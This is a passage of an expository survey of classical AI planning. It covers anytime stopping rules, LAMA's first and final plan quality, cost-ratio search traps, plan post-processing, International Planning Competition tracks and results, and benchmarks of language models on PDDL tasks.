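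Looking only one second ahead can be a mistake, however. If the next second will certainly bring nothing but the one after it will certainly bring the plan of cost 6, a rule that looks one second ahead stops at once. Searching for both seconds would cost 1 and save 2. Hansen and Zilberstein (2001), in *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms*, avoid this mistake with dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last possible moment. In its simplest form, the calculation is

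V(q, t) = max { U(q, t), Σ P(q′ | q) · V(q′, t + 1) }.

Here U(q, t) is the value of stopping at time t with a plan of quality q, and P(q′ | q) is the probability that one more step of computation will change the quality from q to q′. The sum is over all possible values of q′. V is the value of making the best choice now and at every later step. The algorithm should stop when U is at least as large as the sum. Simon's house seller could set daily thresholds similarly.

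These probabilities usually come from running the algorithm on many similar problems beforehand and recording how quality improves over time. Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein (2018), in *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction*, object that this takes a lot of preparation and makes the rule less accurate. Their method predicts future improvement from the current run, without any preparation, and they report that it outperforms the older techniques.

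### What happens without a stopping rule

Given unlimited time and memory, LAMA would end with an optimal plan. Costs are whole numbers, so each new plan lowers the bound by at least 1, and LAMA can restart only finitely many times. Each search covers finitely many states, so it must also end. While the bound is above C\*, a search cannot run out of states without finding a cheaper plan. Every state along a cheapest plan can be reached at a cost of at most C\*, which is below the bound, so the search would not discard those paths. It would expand the states along the plan one after another until it reached the goal with a plan cheaper than the bound.

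This argument holds even if the heuristics are inaccurate, as long as they never reject a state from which the goal is reachable. The heuristics affect how soon the search finds good plans, but not which plan it ends with.

Hansen and Zhou prove the corresponding theorem for weighted A\* that continues after its first plan, and their experiments show that this search can be a practical way to find optimal plans. They ran it with w = 2 on eight planning competition tasks until it had proved its plan optimal. It needed at most about 1.1 per cent more expansions than A\* and was faster on six of the eight tasks. The bound from the first plans let it discard states that A\* has to store. On Depots-7, it stored 7.8 million states and took 249 seconds, while A\* stored 21 million and took 368 seconds.

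On six of the eight tasks, it found the optimal plan within the first 15 per cent of its expansions (0.5 per cent on Depots-7) and spent the rest proving that the plan was optimal.

LAMA would usually need much longer for such a proof, because it can discard states only by their g values. In the Gripper task with 42 balls, a search that restarts in this way finds the optimal plan in less than a second. To prove that no shorter plan exists, it would have to go through nearly all of the roughly 4 quadrillion reachable states. On tasks of this size, LAMA keeps searching for a cheaper plan until it runs out of time or memory.

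## How far first plans fall from the cheapest plan

LAMA's first search is greedy, so there is no limit on the ratio between the cost of its first plan and that of the cheapest one. Suppose the step from B to G in the four-state graph costs 1,000 instead of 4. The heuristic still estimates 1 for B, and it remains admissible and consistent because neither property requires estimates to be close to the true cost. Greedy search goes through B as before and returns a plan of cost 1,004, although there is one of cost 6. Raising the cost of that step further can make the ratio arbitrarily large. Weighted A\* with w = 2 would avoid the mistake, because G would have f = 1,004 and A only f = 9.

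In ordinary puzzles, too, a first plan can cost many times more than the cheapest one. *Cost-Based Heuristic Search is Sensitive to the Ratio of Operator Costs* (Wilt and Ruml, 2011) describes a 15-puzzle instance that A\* solved in 28 moves. Greedy search expanded only 881 nodes, compared with 76,599 for A\*, but its plan had 168 moves. On stacks of 14 pancakes, greedy plans averaged 7,532 flips, while plans from weighted A\* with w = 3 averaged 15.

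### Measuring the gap when C\* is unknown

Satisficing planners are most useful on tasks that optimal planners cannot solve, so C\* is usually unknown for the tasks where the gap matters. In a few domains a formula gives C\*, such as 3n − 1 for Gripper. Otherwise, researchers use the cost of the cheapest known plan, called a reference plan, as an upper bound on C\* and prove a lower bound. If the reference plan costs 100 and the lower bound is 80, a plan cost of 120 is between 1.2 and 1.5 times C\*.

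For most tasks in the 2008 competition, the organisers produced reference plans by hand or with solvers written for the domain. These plans are not necessarily optimal. When Richter and Westphal found cheaper plans for some tasks, LAMA's competition score fell from 236 to 227, although its plans had not changed. For older tasks they had no independent references, so the best plan in their comparison automatically received full marks. They warn that this can exaggerate the differences between planners.

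A planner can close the gap between its first plan and the cheapest one by repeatedly looking for a cheaper plan. In *Cost Optimal Planning as Satisfiability*, Abdulaziz (2021) starts from an upper bound on the cost and writes a logical formula that can be satisfied only if a cheaper plan exists. If a solver satisfies the formula, the solution gives a cheaper plan, whose cost becomes the new upper bound. If the solver proves that the formula can't be satisfied, the last cost was optimal. The formula must also limit the number of actions, but a cheapest plan may be very long when some actions have zero cost. Abdulaziz therefore derives a limit that allows at least one cheapest plan. The method proved some costs optimal that a search with the LM-cut heuristic could not.

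*Is This a Good Decision?* (Eisenhut, Fišer and colleagues, 2025) studies how to check whether a single action, rather than a whole plan, is optimal in a given state, for instance to test a learned policy. The simplest method uses two A\* searches. In the original four-state graph, the cheapest plan from S costs 6, while going to B first costs at least 4 + 4 = 8, so that decision adds at least 2 to the cost.

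### LAMA's first and final plans

Richter and Westphal's experiments on the 2008 competition tasks also measure how much LAMA's plans improve within 30 minutes. On the competition's scale, a plan that costs 25 per cent more than the reference plan scores 0.8. LAMA solved 252 of the 270 tasks. Averaged over those 252, its first plans scored about 0.72 and its final plans 0.90. The first plans therefore cost roughly 38 per cent more than the reference plans, and the final plans roughly 11 per cent more.

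The averages hide large differences between domains:

| Domain | Tasks solved | First plans | Final plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openstacks | 30 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| Elevators | 25 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| Peg Solitaire | 30 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| Transport | 30 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Cyber Security | 30 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

In Openstacks, a factory makes products one type at a time, and each customer's order takes up storage space from its first product to its last. Any sequence of products is a valid plan, but finding the one that needs the least space is NP-hard. LAMA's landmarks include starting each order, so its first search starts most orders early and leaves many half-finished at the same time. Without the landmark heuristic, the first plans scored 0.66 on average, but the search expanded many more states. Because LAMA found its first plan sooner with the heuristic, it had time to find up to 21 successively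 better plans per task, and it reached its final score within five minutes.

### Why counting costs lowered the score

Richter and Westphal compared LAMA's sum of estimated cost and estimated number of actions with versions that counted only actions or only cost, each with and without landmarks:

| Heuristics | Tasks solved | Score, first plans | Score, final plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| FF, actions only | 254 | 180 | 220 |
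| FF, cost only | 224 | 171 | 194 |
| FF, sum of both | 223 | 162 | 201 |
| FF and landmarks, actions only | 254 | 182 | 229 |
| FF and landmarks, cost only | 249 | 183 | 217 |
| FF and landmarks, sum of both (LAMA) | 252 | 182 | 227 |

The competition rewarded only low cost, yet heuristics that ignored cost got the best final score. Without landmarks, the cost-only version's first plans cost about 12 per cent less than the actions-only version's on the 219 tasks both solved, but later searches reduced the difference to 1 per cent. The cost-only version also solved 30 fewer tasks, and an unsolved task scores 0. Both versions ended with an average of 0.87 per solved task, so the 26-point difference in their final scores came from the number of tasks solved.

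Most of the missing tasks were in two domains. In Elevators, the cost-only version solved 15 tasks and the actions-only version solved all 30. Moving a slow lift by n floors costs 6 + n, moving a fast one costs 2 + 3n, and boarding and leaving cost nothing. If the lifts are already in place, taking one passenger up eight floors costs 26 in a fast lift and 20 in two slow lifts with a change halfway. The heuristic estimates each passenger's journey separately, so it favours slow lifts and doesn't count the savings when many passengers share a fast one. On the 15 tasks that both versions solved, the cost-only version's first plans averaged 67 actions instead of 55 and cost 16 per cent more.

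The cost estimates also made correct moves look bad. Suppose a slow lift has to visit floors 0, 4 and 8. From floor 4, the heuristic adds the costs of going to floors 0 and 8, which are 10 each, and gets 20. From floor 0, it adds 10 for floor 4 and 14 for floor 8, and gets 24. A lift that leaves the middle to deliver a passenger therefore seems to move further from the goal. If the heuristic counts only actions, the estimate is two moves from either floor. With costs, the search tries many ways of boarding the waiting passengers before it accepts the move.

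Limits on how many passengers a lift can hold make this worse. When Richter and Westphal removed the limits, the cost-only version solved 29 tasks, and its first plans were better than those of the actions-only version in 17 tasks and worse in 6.

In PARC Printer, which plans the route of paper through a large printer, the cost-only version again solved far fewer tasks (16 instead of 25), but its plans were cheaper. In Cyber Security, where costs represent the risk that an attacker will be caught, counting costs improved the overall score. The estimates there were accurate even for long plans, so looking for a cheap plan did not misdirect the search. Adding landmarks recovered most of the coverage lost in other domains, which is why LAMA itself did almost as well as the version that ignores costs.

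### The trap of very cheap actions

Cushing and colleagues argue that the problem goes beyond particular heuristics. A search that ranks states by cost can get stuck exploring low-cost actions, because a long series of them still ranks ahead of a single high-cost action.

Their simplest example is a counter with k bits. It starts at 0, can go up or down by 1, and wraps around, so that going down from 0 leads to the highest number. Each step costs 1, except that wrapping around costs 2<sup>k−1</sup>. The goal is the second-highest number, 2<sup>k</sup> − 2. With k = 10, there are two direct plans:

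- count up 1,022 times, at a cost of 1,022;
- count down twice, at a cost of 512 + 1 = 513.

The two-action plan is both shorter and cheaper. But without a heuristic, a search that always extends the cheapest path counts up to about 512 before it finishes this plan. A search that extends the shortest path finds it after a few expansions. With k = 40, the cost-based search goes through about 550 billion states first, while the length-based search still needs only a few expansions.

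They acknowledge that they chose the goal to suit their argument. For goals in the lower half of the range, the cheapest plan is to count up, and the cost-based search finds it twice as fast because the length-based search spends half its time counting down. They reply that doubling the work is the most that searching by length can lose in those cases, which is far less than the possible loss from searching by cost, which can make a two-action plan impossible to find in practice.

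The trap is worse when the search branches. Suppose every state allows two cheap actions and two that cost ten times as much, and no two sequences lead to the same state. A plan with five cheap and five expensive actions costs as much as 55 cheap ones. There are about a million (4<sup>10</sup>) sequences of ten actions, but about 36 quadrillion (2<sup>55</sup>) sequences of 55 cheap ones. Without a heuristic, a cost-based search may have to go through all 36 quadrillion before it can rule out a cheaper plan.

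For a realistic case, they take air travel, where a flight costs about 10,000 times as much as boarding. If the heuristic overlooks one necessary flight, the search can try thousands of boarding and leaving actions before their total cost matches that flight. With more than about eight passengers, LAMA found a first plan but could not complete any later search. They then changed LAMA to estimate the number of actions in a cheap plan, while still using true costs to discard states. This version, LAMA-size, found the same first plans and then improved them:

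| Domain | LAMA | LAMA-size |
|---|---|---|
| Air travel | 70.8% | 83.0% |
| Elevators | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| Woodworking | 76.6% | 64.1% |

The percentages are competition scores. Woodworking was a deliberate test of the opposite case, since its costs vary less and its actions all concern one type of object. There the change made LAMA worse. In Richter and Westphal's own figures, LAMA likewise scored higher (24 points) than the version that ignored costs (20 points). Cushing and colleagues also concede that LAMA did much better on air travel than their theory predicts. They attribute this to features of the planner that make it follow some paths deeply before turning back.

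In *Surrogate Search As a Way to Combat Harmful Effects of Ill-behaved Evaluation Functions*, Cushing, Benton and colleagues (2017) later extended the argument to plans in which actions run at the same time and the objective is to finish early. An unnecessary action that runs alongside a longer one doesn't delay the finish, so a search that ranks states by finishing time can keep adding such actions. The researchers recommend guiding the search by a substitute measure that grows with every action but still roughly follows the real objective.

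### What a high cost ratio does and does not predict

The counter example uses no heuristic, but Wilt and Ruml prove that even a good one often cannot prevent the problem. In a puzzle where every move can be undone, a consistent heuristic changes by at most the cost of the move, so the cheapest move, of cost δ, raises f = g + h by at most 2δ. If A\* reaches a state where h is too low by e, f must rise by e before A\* can exclude the paths below it, which takes at least e/(2δ) of the cheapest moves. If b such moves are always available and never lead to the same state twice, the number of extra states is at least about b<sup>e/(2δ)</sup>.

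They tested this on the 15-puzzle instance with the 28-move solution, in which the 14 and 15 tiles have to change places. One of them has to move out of the way first, and the heuristic does not foresee this. If every move costs 1, moving the 14 tile away raises f by 2. If a move costs the number on the tile, f rises by 28, and if it costs the square of that number, by 392. The positions and the possible moves are the same in all three versions, but the number of expansions is very different:

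| Cost of moving a tile | A\* | Weighted A\*, w = 3 | Greedy search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76,599 | 19,800 | 881 |
| Its number | 482,948 | 94,301 | 36,932 |
| Its number squared | over 3.5 million, no plan | 1,699,265 | 1,156,044 |

On grids, however, a high ratio between the highest and lowest action cost did little harm. Wilt and Ruml used maps of 1,200 rows where the cost of leaving a cell depends on its row, so steps at one edge cost hundreds of times as much as steps at the other. Greedy search and weighted A\* solved all of these problems. Neighbouring steps cost almost the same, so a search cannot find many cheap steps next to an expensive one, and many paths lead to the same cell, so the search soon detects that it is revisiting cells. A high cost ratio is therefore harmful only if cheap actions are also available nearly everywhere and keep leading to new states.

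A search that ignores action costs can return very costly plans. On stacks of 14 pancakes where larger pancakes cost more to flip, greedy search on cost and weighted A\* failed to solve every instance, whatever the weight. A search guided only by the number of remaining steps solved them all in 0.7 seconds on average, but its plans had an average cost of 508,131. Explicit estimation search, which uses estimates of both steps and cost, took 1.6 seconds with w = 10 and found plans with an average cost of 934. These results support guiding a search partly by the number of actions, as LAMA-size does, much more than they support ignoring cost.

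### Domains with a guaranteed limit

In some domains, a proof limits the gap between first and optimal plans for every task, not just those tested in experiments. One such domain is Blocksworld, where a planner rearranges towers of blocks. A block is misplaced if it, or any block below it, is not where the goal requires. A planner can put all the misplaced blocks on the table and then build the required towers. This method never needs more than twice the minimum number of moves, because it moves each misplaced block at most twice, and any plan must move each one at least once.

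A similar argument works for the delivery truck with unlimited capacity, if every action costs 1. Delivering one parcel at a time takes at most four actions per parcel, and any plan needs at least two, so the plan costs less than twice the minimum. The truck can instead collect all the parcels on one round and deliver them on a second. With p parcels and n places to visit, this takes at most 2p + 2n actions, while any plan needs at least 2p + n. Since n can't be more than 2p, the two-round plan costs at most 1.5 times the minimum.

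The worst case for delivering parcels one at a time depends on how much driving costs relative to loading. Moving 50 parcels from A to B this way takes 100 drives, when 2 are enough. If driving costs far more than loading, the plan can cost nearly 50 times the minimum.

Helmert, Mattmüller and Röger, in *Approximation Properties of Planning Benchmarks*, classify all the propositional domains (those without numbers or durations) from the first four planning competitions in this way. They use four standard classes from complexity theory:

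| Class | What a polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee |
|---|---|
| PO | an optimal plan |
| APX | a plan within some constant factor of C\* |
| poly-APX | a plan within a factor that grows polynomially with the size of the task |
| NPO | nothing in general; the class only requires that solutions are short and easy to check |

Each class contains the ones above it. Gripper and Schedule are in PO because polynomial-time algorithms solve them optimally. The delivery truck and Blocksworld are in APX, by the arguments above. In transport domains with limited fuel, deciding whether any plan exists is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a plan within even a very loose factor of optimal unless P = NP.

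These guarantees come from methods designed for one domain. A general planner such as LAMA does not use the argument about misplaced blocks, so it may return a worse plan than the simple method.

### Removing unnecessary actions

Some of the extra cost in a plan comes from unnecessary actions. *Action Elimination and Plan Neighborhood Graph Search* (Nakhost and Müller, 2010) describes two ways to improve a finished plan from any planner.

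Action elimination tries removing each action in turn, from the start of the plan. If later actions then lack a precondition, it removes those too. If the remaining actions still reach the goal, it keeps the shorter plan. Otherwise it restores the removed actions and moves on. In the parcel task, suppose a planner returns "load, unload, load, drive to the house, unload", at a cost of 10. Without the first load, the first unload is impossible because the parcel isn't in the van. The other three actions still deliver the parcel, so the cost falls to 8.

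The running time grows with the square of the plan's length, and a run took less than a second on average. Finding the best set of actions to remove is NP-hard, and the method does not always succeed. It also cannot replace an action, so it will never find the route over the bridge, which costs only 7.

Plan neighbourhood graph search can find that route. It runs a small search from every state along the plan, with a fixed limit on expansions, and joins all the states it finds into one graph. It then computes the cheapest path through this graph. A small search from the state where the loaded van is at the depot reaches the bridge and then the house, where it meets the old plan again, so the route over the bridge becomes part of the graph. If time remains, the method doubles the limit and starts again from the improved plan.

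They measured the effect on plans from FF and from Arvand, a planner that relies on random exploration, in four domains of the 2004 competition. The scores compare each plan with the best one in the experiments:

| Post-processing | Arvand's plans | FF's plans |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 112 |
| Action elimination | 110 | 113 |
| Neighbourhood search | 153 | 126 |
| Both in turn | 167 | 127 |

Arvand's plans contained many useless actions, and FF's contained few. Alternating between removing useless actions and searching for shortcuts helps because a new shortcut can make earlier preparations unnecessary. The combination improved the best published plans for 60 of the 270 tasks from 2008. It also improved LAMA's plans, with the best results when LAMA ran for 24 of the 30 minutes and post-processing for the other 6. Plans improved little in Cyber Security and in Openstacks, where one poor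 decision affects the whole schedule.

### Replacing parts of a plan

Neighbourhood search tends to run out of memory on large tasks. Siddiqui and Haslum (2015), in *Continuing Plan Quality Optimisation*, compared it with several planners on 182 large tasks, with up to seven hours for each. Neighbourhood search found 95 per cent of its improvements in under ten minutes. LAMA's average score rose by only 2.7 per cent between the first hour and the seventh, although the best plans from all the methods show that a rise of at least 14.6 per cent was possible.

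Their own system, BDPO2, improves a plan piece by piece:

1. Work out which actions really have to come before which others, and group related actions into blocks. Two deliveries that alternate in the original plan can become two separate blocks.
2. Choose a part of the plan that could be carried out without interruption. If a lower bound proves that this part is already as cheap as possible, skip it.
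3. Give another planner a short time, 15 seconds at first, to find a cheaper way between the same two points.
4. Combine the improvements that fit together, and repeat with the new plan.

The system also learns which of its planners succeeds most often on the current task. Step 1 regroups the actions because those that belong together are often far apart in the original plan. Without this regrouping, the total improvement was 28.7 per cent smaller.

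Running a planner, then neighbourhood search, then BDPO2 gave the best results. On the 164 tasks where some method had improved on the starting plan, this sequence found the best known plan in 66 per cent of cases, and in 24 per cent no other method matched it. But LAMA alone found more of the uniquely best plans in five domains, including Openstacks. In Openstacks, the smallest part worth replacing is often almost the entire plan, and the searches in step 3 are too short for that.

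Only 4 per cent of the sequence's plans matched a known lower bound. For the other 96 per cent, there could be a gap because the plan is not optimal, because the lower bound is too low, or both.

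## The International Planning Competition and its separate tracks

Many of the benchmark tasks in the previous sections come from the International Planning Competition, which planning researchers have held every few years since 1998. Entrants are programs that must solve tasks their developers have not seen. The classical tasks are written in PDDL (the Planning Domain Definition Language), a standard format for the initial state, goal and actions. Over the years, the organisers have moved from a single ranking of entrants to a separate track for each kind of request.

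### From one ranking to three tracks

In the first three competitions, all planners competed against each other (Taitler, Alford and colleagues, 2024, *The 2023 International Planning Competition*). The first organisers judged planners mainly by coverage, the number of tasks a planner solves within its time and memory limits. An optimal planner got no credit for proving its plans optimal, and because such proofs take so long, it had little chance against a planner such as FF. In 2004 the organisers gave optimal planners a separate track.

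In 2008 the satisficing track began to measure plan quality. The International Planning Competition's *Evaluation schema* for that year introduced the cost ratio used to score LAMA, which did not depend on how long a planner took within the time limit. The organisers changed this measure in 2011 and 2014 and went back to it in 2018. The agile track, which started in 2014, scores planners on speed, regardless of plan cost. The 2018 competition also had a track for finding any plan below a given cost.

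### What should an optimal planner minimize?

A plan can be optimal by one measure but not by another. In 2004, entrants to the optimal track could choose their own measure, and several chose the number of time steps, where actions that don't interfere can share a step. In the parcel task from the first section, the direct road gives a plan with 3 steps and a cost of 8, while the route over the bridge gives one with 4 steps and a cost of 7, so a planner that minimizes steps has to return the direct road plan despite its higher cost.

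Counting steps suits planners that translate a task into a logical formula. They check whether there is a plan with one step, then two, and so on, and slow down as the formula grows. If the van has to take ten parcels along the direct road, the plan has 21 actions (ten to load, one to drive and ten to unload) but still only 3 steps. Planners of this kind won the optimal track in 2004 and 2006.

In July 2006 Subbarao Kambhampati criticised this in a blog post, *On the suboptimality of the Optimal Planning Track at IPC*. Kambhampati argued that competitors should not choose the measure organisers use to judge them, and that hardly any user cares about the number of steps. In Kambhampati's view, the only reasonable measure in classical planning is total cost, or the number of actions if they all cost the same, and anyone who wants steps to represent time should use tasks whose actions have durations.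 The rule also shut out heuristic search planners that could guarantee the lowest cost, and it had led people to believe that optimal planning only meant solving formulas. Kambhampati expected the winners to lose much of their advantage if cost counted, but thought they might still be the best at proving that no plan exists below a certain cost.

Most commenters on the post agreed. One, who signed as Malte, called it "an appalling situation" that nobody knew the state of the art in optimal planning. Jörg Hoffmann, one of the 2004 organisers, also wanted finer distinctions in future but defended the earlier decision. He said there had barely been enough support for an optimal track, and splitting a small group of entrants further would have made the results hard to understand. He also asked what use a planner would be if it minimized cost but could solve only the tiniest examples.

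Another commenter, P@trik, disputed that entrants in 2006 had been free to choose a measure, because the basic version of PDDL gave them no way to state one. The default was total time, which means the number of steps if actions have no durations. P@trik also described a result that supports Kambhampati's prediction. In the Openstacks domain, which the organisers had written so that no two actions could share a step, planners that minimize the number of actions beat two leading formula-based planners.

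By 2008 the competition had tasks with action costs, and the optimal track required the lowest total cost. The first result partly confirmed Hoffmann's worry. *An Overview of the International Planning Competition* (Coles, Coles and colleagues, 2019) reports that a baseline that searched without any heuristic solved one more task than the winner. In 2018 the winner solved 126 tasks, while a search without a heuristic solved 84.

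### One plan, three scores

Suppose that a planner finds a plan of cost 12 after 30 seconds, and the reference plan is optimal and costs 10. The 2023 rules would score this plan as follows:

| Track | Time limit | Score for a task | Score here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 30 minutes | 1 for an optimal plan, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Satisficing | 30 minutes | C\*/C | 10/12 = 0.83 |
| Agile | 5 minutes | 1 − log(T)/log(300) | 1 − log(30)/log(300) = 0.40 |

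In these formulas, C is the cost of the planner's best plan, C\* is the cost of the reference plan (which is not always optimal), and T is the time in seconds. A planner that solves a task in less than a second gets the full point in the agile track, and an unsolved task scores 0 in every track.

The agile score would still be 0.40 if the plan cost 1,000. Above one second, halving the time adds about 0.12 to the score, whether it drops from 200 seconds to 100 or from 4 to 2.

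In the satisficing track, the planner still has 29 and a half minutes to improve its score. A plan of cost 11 would raise the score to 0.91, and a plan of cost 10 would raise it to 1. Unlike Simon's house seller, an entrant in this track maximizes plan quality under a time limit.

The ratio also makes coverage valuable. A planner that solves one more task at twice the reference cost gains 0.5 points. To gain as much by improving its plans, it would have to cut the cost from 12 to the reference cost of 10 on three tasks.

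Taitler and colleagues stress that reference plans should not depend on the entrants. If they do, adding a planner can change how the others rank against each other. Suppose planner X finds plans of cost 10 and 20 for two tasks, and planner Y finds plans of cost 20 and 10. If the best entrant's plan is the reference, both score 1.5. If a third planner then finds a plan of cost 5 for the first task, X drops to 1 and Y to 1.25, which puts Y ahead. In 2023 the organisers found optimal reference plans for most tasks and used an entrant's plan in only very few cases.

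### The 2023 results

The 2023 competition had seven new domains with 20 tasks each. Ragnarok won the optimal track, solving 77 tasks. It is a portfolio, meaning it combines several planners, including an ordinary state-space search and a symbolic search.

The organisers also ran two simple baselines. A\* with no heuristic solved 50 tasks, and A\* with LM-cut, the heuristic from the Gripper experiments, solved 34. Half of this difference comes from the Rubik's Cube domain, where turning a face moves different pieces depending on where they are. LM-cut can't handle such conditional effects, and neither could many of the entrants. On the other six domains, the search without a heuristic still solved more tasks, 42 to 34.

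Scorpion Maidu and Levitron, a portfolio that adds another planner to Scorpion Maidu, shared first place in the satisficing track. Scorpion Maidu scored 71.9 and Levitron 71.8. The organisers' baseline was the 2011 version of LAMA, which scored 68.8. Only three entrants beat it. The score tables in Fišer and Pommerening (2023), *International Planning Competition 2023 Classical Tracks*, show how much the result varied between domains:

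| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | LAMA | Best score of any planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding | 6.8 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| Labyrinth | 0.0 | 1.0 | 14.1 |
| Quantum circuits | 19.6 | 17.9 | 19.7 |
| Recharging Robots | 13.9 | 13.2 | 14.0 |
| Ricochet Robots | 11.4 | 9.8 | 15.3 |
| Rubik's Cube | 14.2 | 12.2 | 14.2 |
| Slitherlink | 6.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 |

Neither winner solved any tasks in Labyrinth, where a robot has to escape from a maze that changes as it moves. The planner that scored 14.1 got less than half of the winners' points overall, so the final ranking is a poor guide to choosing a planner for a problem like Labyrinth. In Slitherlink, a logic puzzle, every plan for a task is optimal, so a solved task always scores 1 and the satisficing track measures only coverage in this domain.

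In the agile track, the organisers ran only LAMA's first search as a baseline. It scored 40.28, higher than any entrant. The baseline was not eligible to win, so DecStar won the track with 40.25, although it was not the best planner in any single domain.

Fišer and Pommerening ask readers not to treat the winners as the state of the art and the other planners as outdated. The seven domains are not a representative sample of planning problems, and Scorpion Maidu's 3-point lead over LAMA could easily change with a different selection. Without the Rubik's Cube domain, the lead would have been about 1 point.

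The competition returned in 2026. The numeric tracks of the International Planning Competition (2026), for tasks with quantities such as fuel, again had optimal, satisficing and agile versions. The programme of ICAPS (2026), a planning conference in Dublin, scheduled the results announcement for 1 July. A track for epistemic planning, in which an agent has to consider what other agents know and believe, ran for the first time. The International Epistemic Planning Competition (2026) ranked planners by coverage first and efficiency second. DEPTH, a planner by Halim Djerroud, came second, according to *DEPTH récompensé lors de la première International Epistemic Planning Competition (IEPC 2026)* (2026), a notice from Djerroud's French university, UVSQ.

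### Twenty-five years of planners on one computer

LAMA did well in 2023, so it is unclear whether satisficing planners have improved much since 2011. *Planner Museum* (Lequen, Joergensen et al., 2026) tested this by running 29 of the best planners from past competitions on the same modern hardware. Collecting them required asking some of the original developers for code and repairing older programs that current compilers reject.

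They used 42 domains from the competitions of 1998 to 2018. Many of the original tasks are too easy for modern planners, so they took newer versions with larger tasks. Each planner had 30 minutes and 4 GiB of memory per task. They removed action costs, which some of the older programs can't read, and counted only coverage, because it is the one measure that every planner's developers had aimed for. These planners each set a new record:

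| Planner | Competition | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| BlackBox2 | 1998 | 42 |
| FF | 2000 | 537 |
| LAMA 2008 | 2008 | 644 |
| LAMA 2011 | 2011 | 781 |
| Mercury | 2014 | 819 |
| Saarplan | 2018 | 926 |
| Levitron | 2023 | 953 |

No planner from the 2002, 2004 or 2006 competitions beat FF. Every competition since 2008 has produced a new record. Levitron solved 22 per cent more tasks than the 2011 version of LAMA.

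In the 2023 satisficing track, by contrast, Levitron scored only 4 per cent more than LAMA. One possible reason is that the competition also counts plan quality. Another is that the developers of recent planners knew the older domains and could test their ideas on them, whereas all seven domains in 2023 were new. DecStar's ranking against Levitron also depends on the measure. DecStar gives up landmarks to save time, which lowers its coverage somewhat. It solved 801 tasks in the museum, well behind Levitron, but beat Levitron by almost 5 points in the agile track.

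Some old planners remain the best for particular domains. System R, from 2000, solved all 30 tasks in the Scanalyzer domain, where almost no other planner solved more than 20. SimPlanner, from 2002, solved about twice as many tasks in the Satellite domain as recent planners.

### Language models on competition tasks

Large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, can also produce plans. They read the task description and write a list of actions, usually after reasoning at length in text. Unlike the planners described so far, they can return an invalid plan, so researchers check the result with a separate program.

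*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compared language models with classical planners on 360 new tasks from eight domains of the 2023 competition's learning track. Each model received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. It could not use tools, so it could not run a search program. The classical planners had 30 minutes per task. To test whether the models relied on familiar words, the researchers also replaced every name in the tasks with a random string, which makes no difference to a classical planner.

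| Planner or model | Solved, normal names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

GPT-5 matched LAMA on the normal tasks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 2026, solved more than any of the classical planners. Gemini solved only 14 fewer tasks when names were randomised. Its written reasoning showed that it often identified four of the eight domains, such as Blocksworld, from their structure alone, so it may have benefited from similar tasks in its training data. But in the four domains it never identified, it solved only 7 fewer tasks in total with random names.

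Language models and classical planners are good at different domains. In Spanner, a worker walks along a one-way path and has to collect enough spanners to tighten all the nuts at the end, and each spanner works only once. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 tasks and LAMA solved 15. LAMA's FF heuristic ignores the single-use limit, so its estimates assume that one spanner can tighten all the nuts. In Rovers, where several vehicles collect samples and take pictures, LAMA solved 34 tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16.

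The language models needed far more computation than classical planners. A classical planner runs on one processor core and often finishes in seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs over 1,000 GiB of graphics memory. Corrêa and colleagues also note that classical planners are still far ahead in optimal planning. They know of no method based purely on a language model that guarantees a lowest-cost plan.

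PlanBench, an older set of tests for language models, has become easy for some of them. Its Blocksworld tasks have at most 5 blocks, while those of Corrêa and colleagues have up to 477. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash solved an average of 97 per cent of the tasks in four PlanBench datasets without help. GPT-5.4 did much worse alone, but with a system of agents that works through PDDL, it solved every task in three of the datasets and more than 90 per cent in the fourth.

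In another 2025 paper, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp had a language model write heuristics and left the planning to a search algorithm. For each domain, the model wrote several heuristics as Python programs, and the researchers kept the one that performed best with greedy best-first search on small training tasks. The search applies the actions itself, so every plan it returns is valid, even if the heuristic is poor. The chosen heuristics solved more new tasks than standard heuristics such as FF's, even though the standard ones ran in much faster C++ code. Focal search could also use such a heuristic.

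*GenePlan* (Murray, Dervovic and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write a complete planner for a domain and an evolutionary process to improve it. The paper scores the results with the satisficing track's ratio, using the lowest-cost plan from any of the compared methods as the reference. Its tests used GPT-4o, an older model, which had great difficulty writing working programs without meaningful names in the PDDL.

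### The quality of language models' plans

Coverage does not measure plan quality. In Blocksworld, Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then built the required towers from scratch. Unlike the simple Blocksworld method in the previous section, this also moves blocks that are already in the right place. If a tall tower is almost right, taking it apart and rebuilding it can require many times the minimum number of moves.

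*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) measured plan quality directly, using Blocksworld tasks with a known optimal plan length. The planner must build one tower from goal blocks that are each buried in a different tower. It has to move every block above a goal block, using two actions per block, and then stack the goal blocks, using two actions for each one except the lowest. If three goal blocks have 4, 2 and 5 blocks above them, the optimal plan has 2 × 11 + 2 × 2 = 26 actions.

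Gemini 3 Pro found optimal plans for some tasks with over 100 goal blocks. LAMA either failed or returned increasingly costly plans from about 25 goal blocks onward. A\* with LM-cut solved none of the tasks, though it had only 60 seconds instead of the competition's 30 minutes. Gemini 3 Pro also did well when Bohnet and colleagues rewrote the tasks as abstract graph problems with no mention of blocks or towers, but it started to fail earlier, at around 90 goal blocks.

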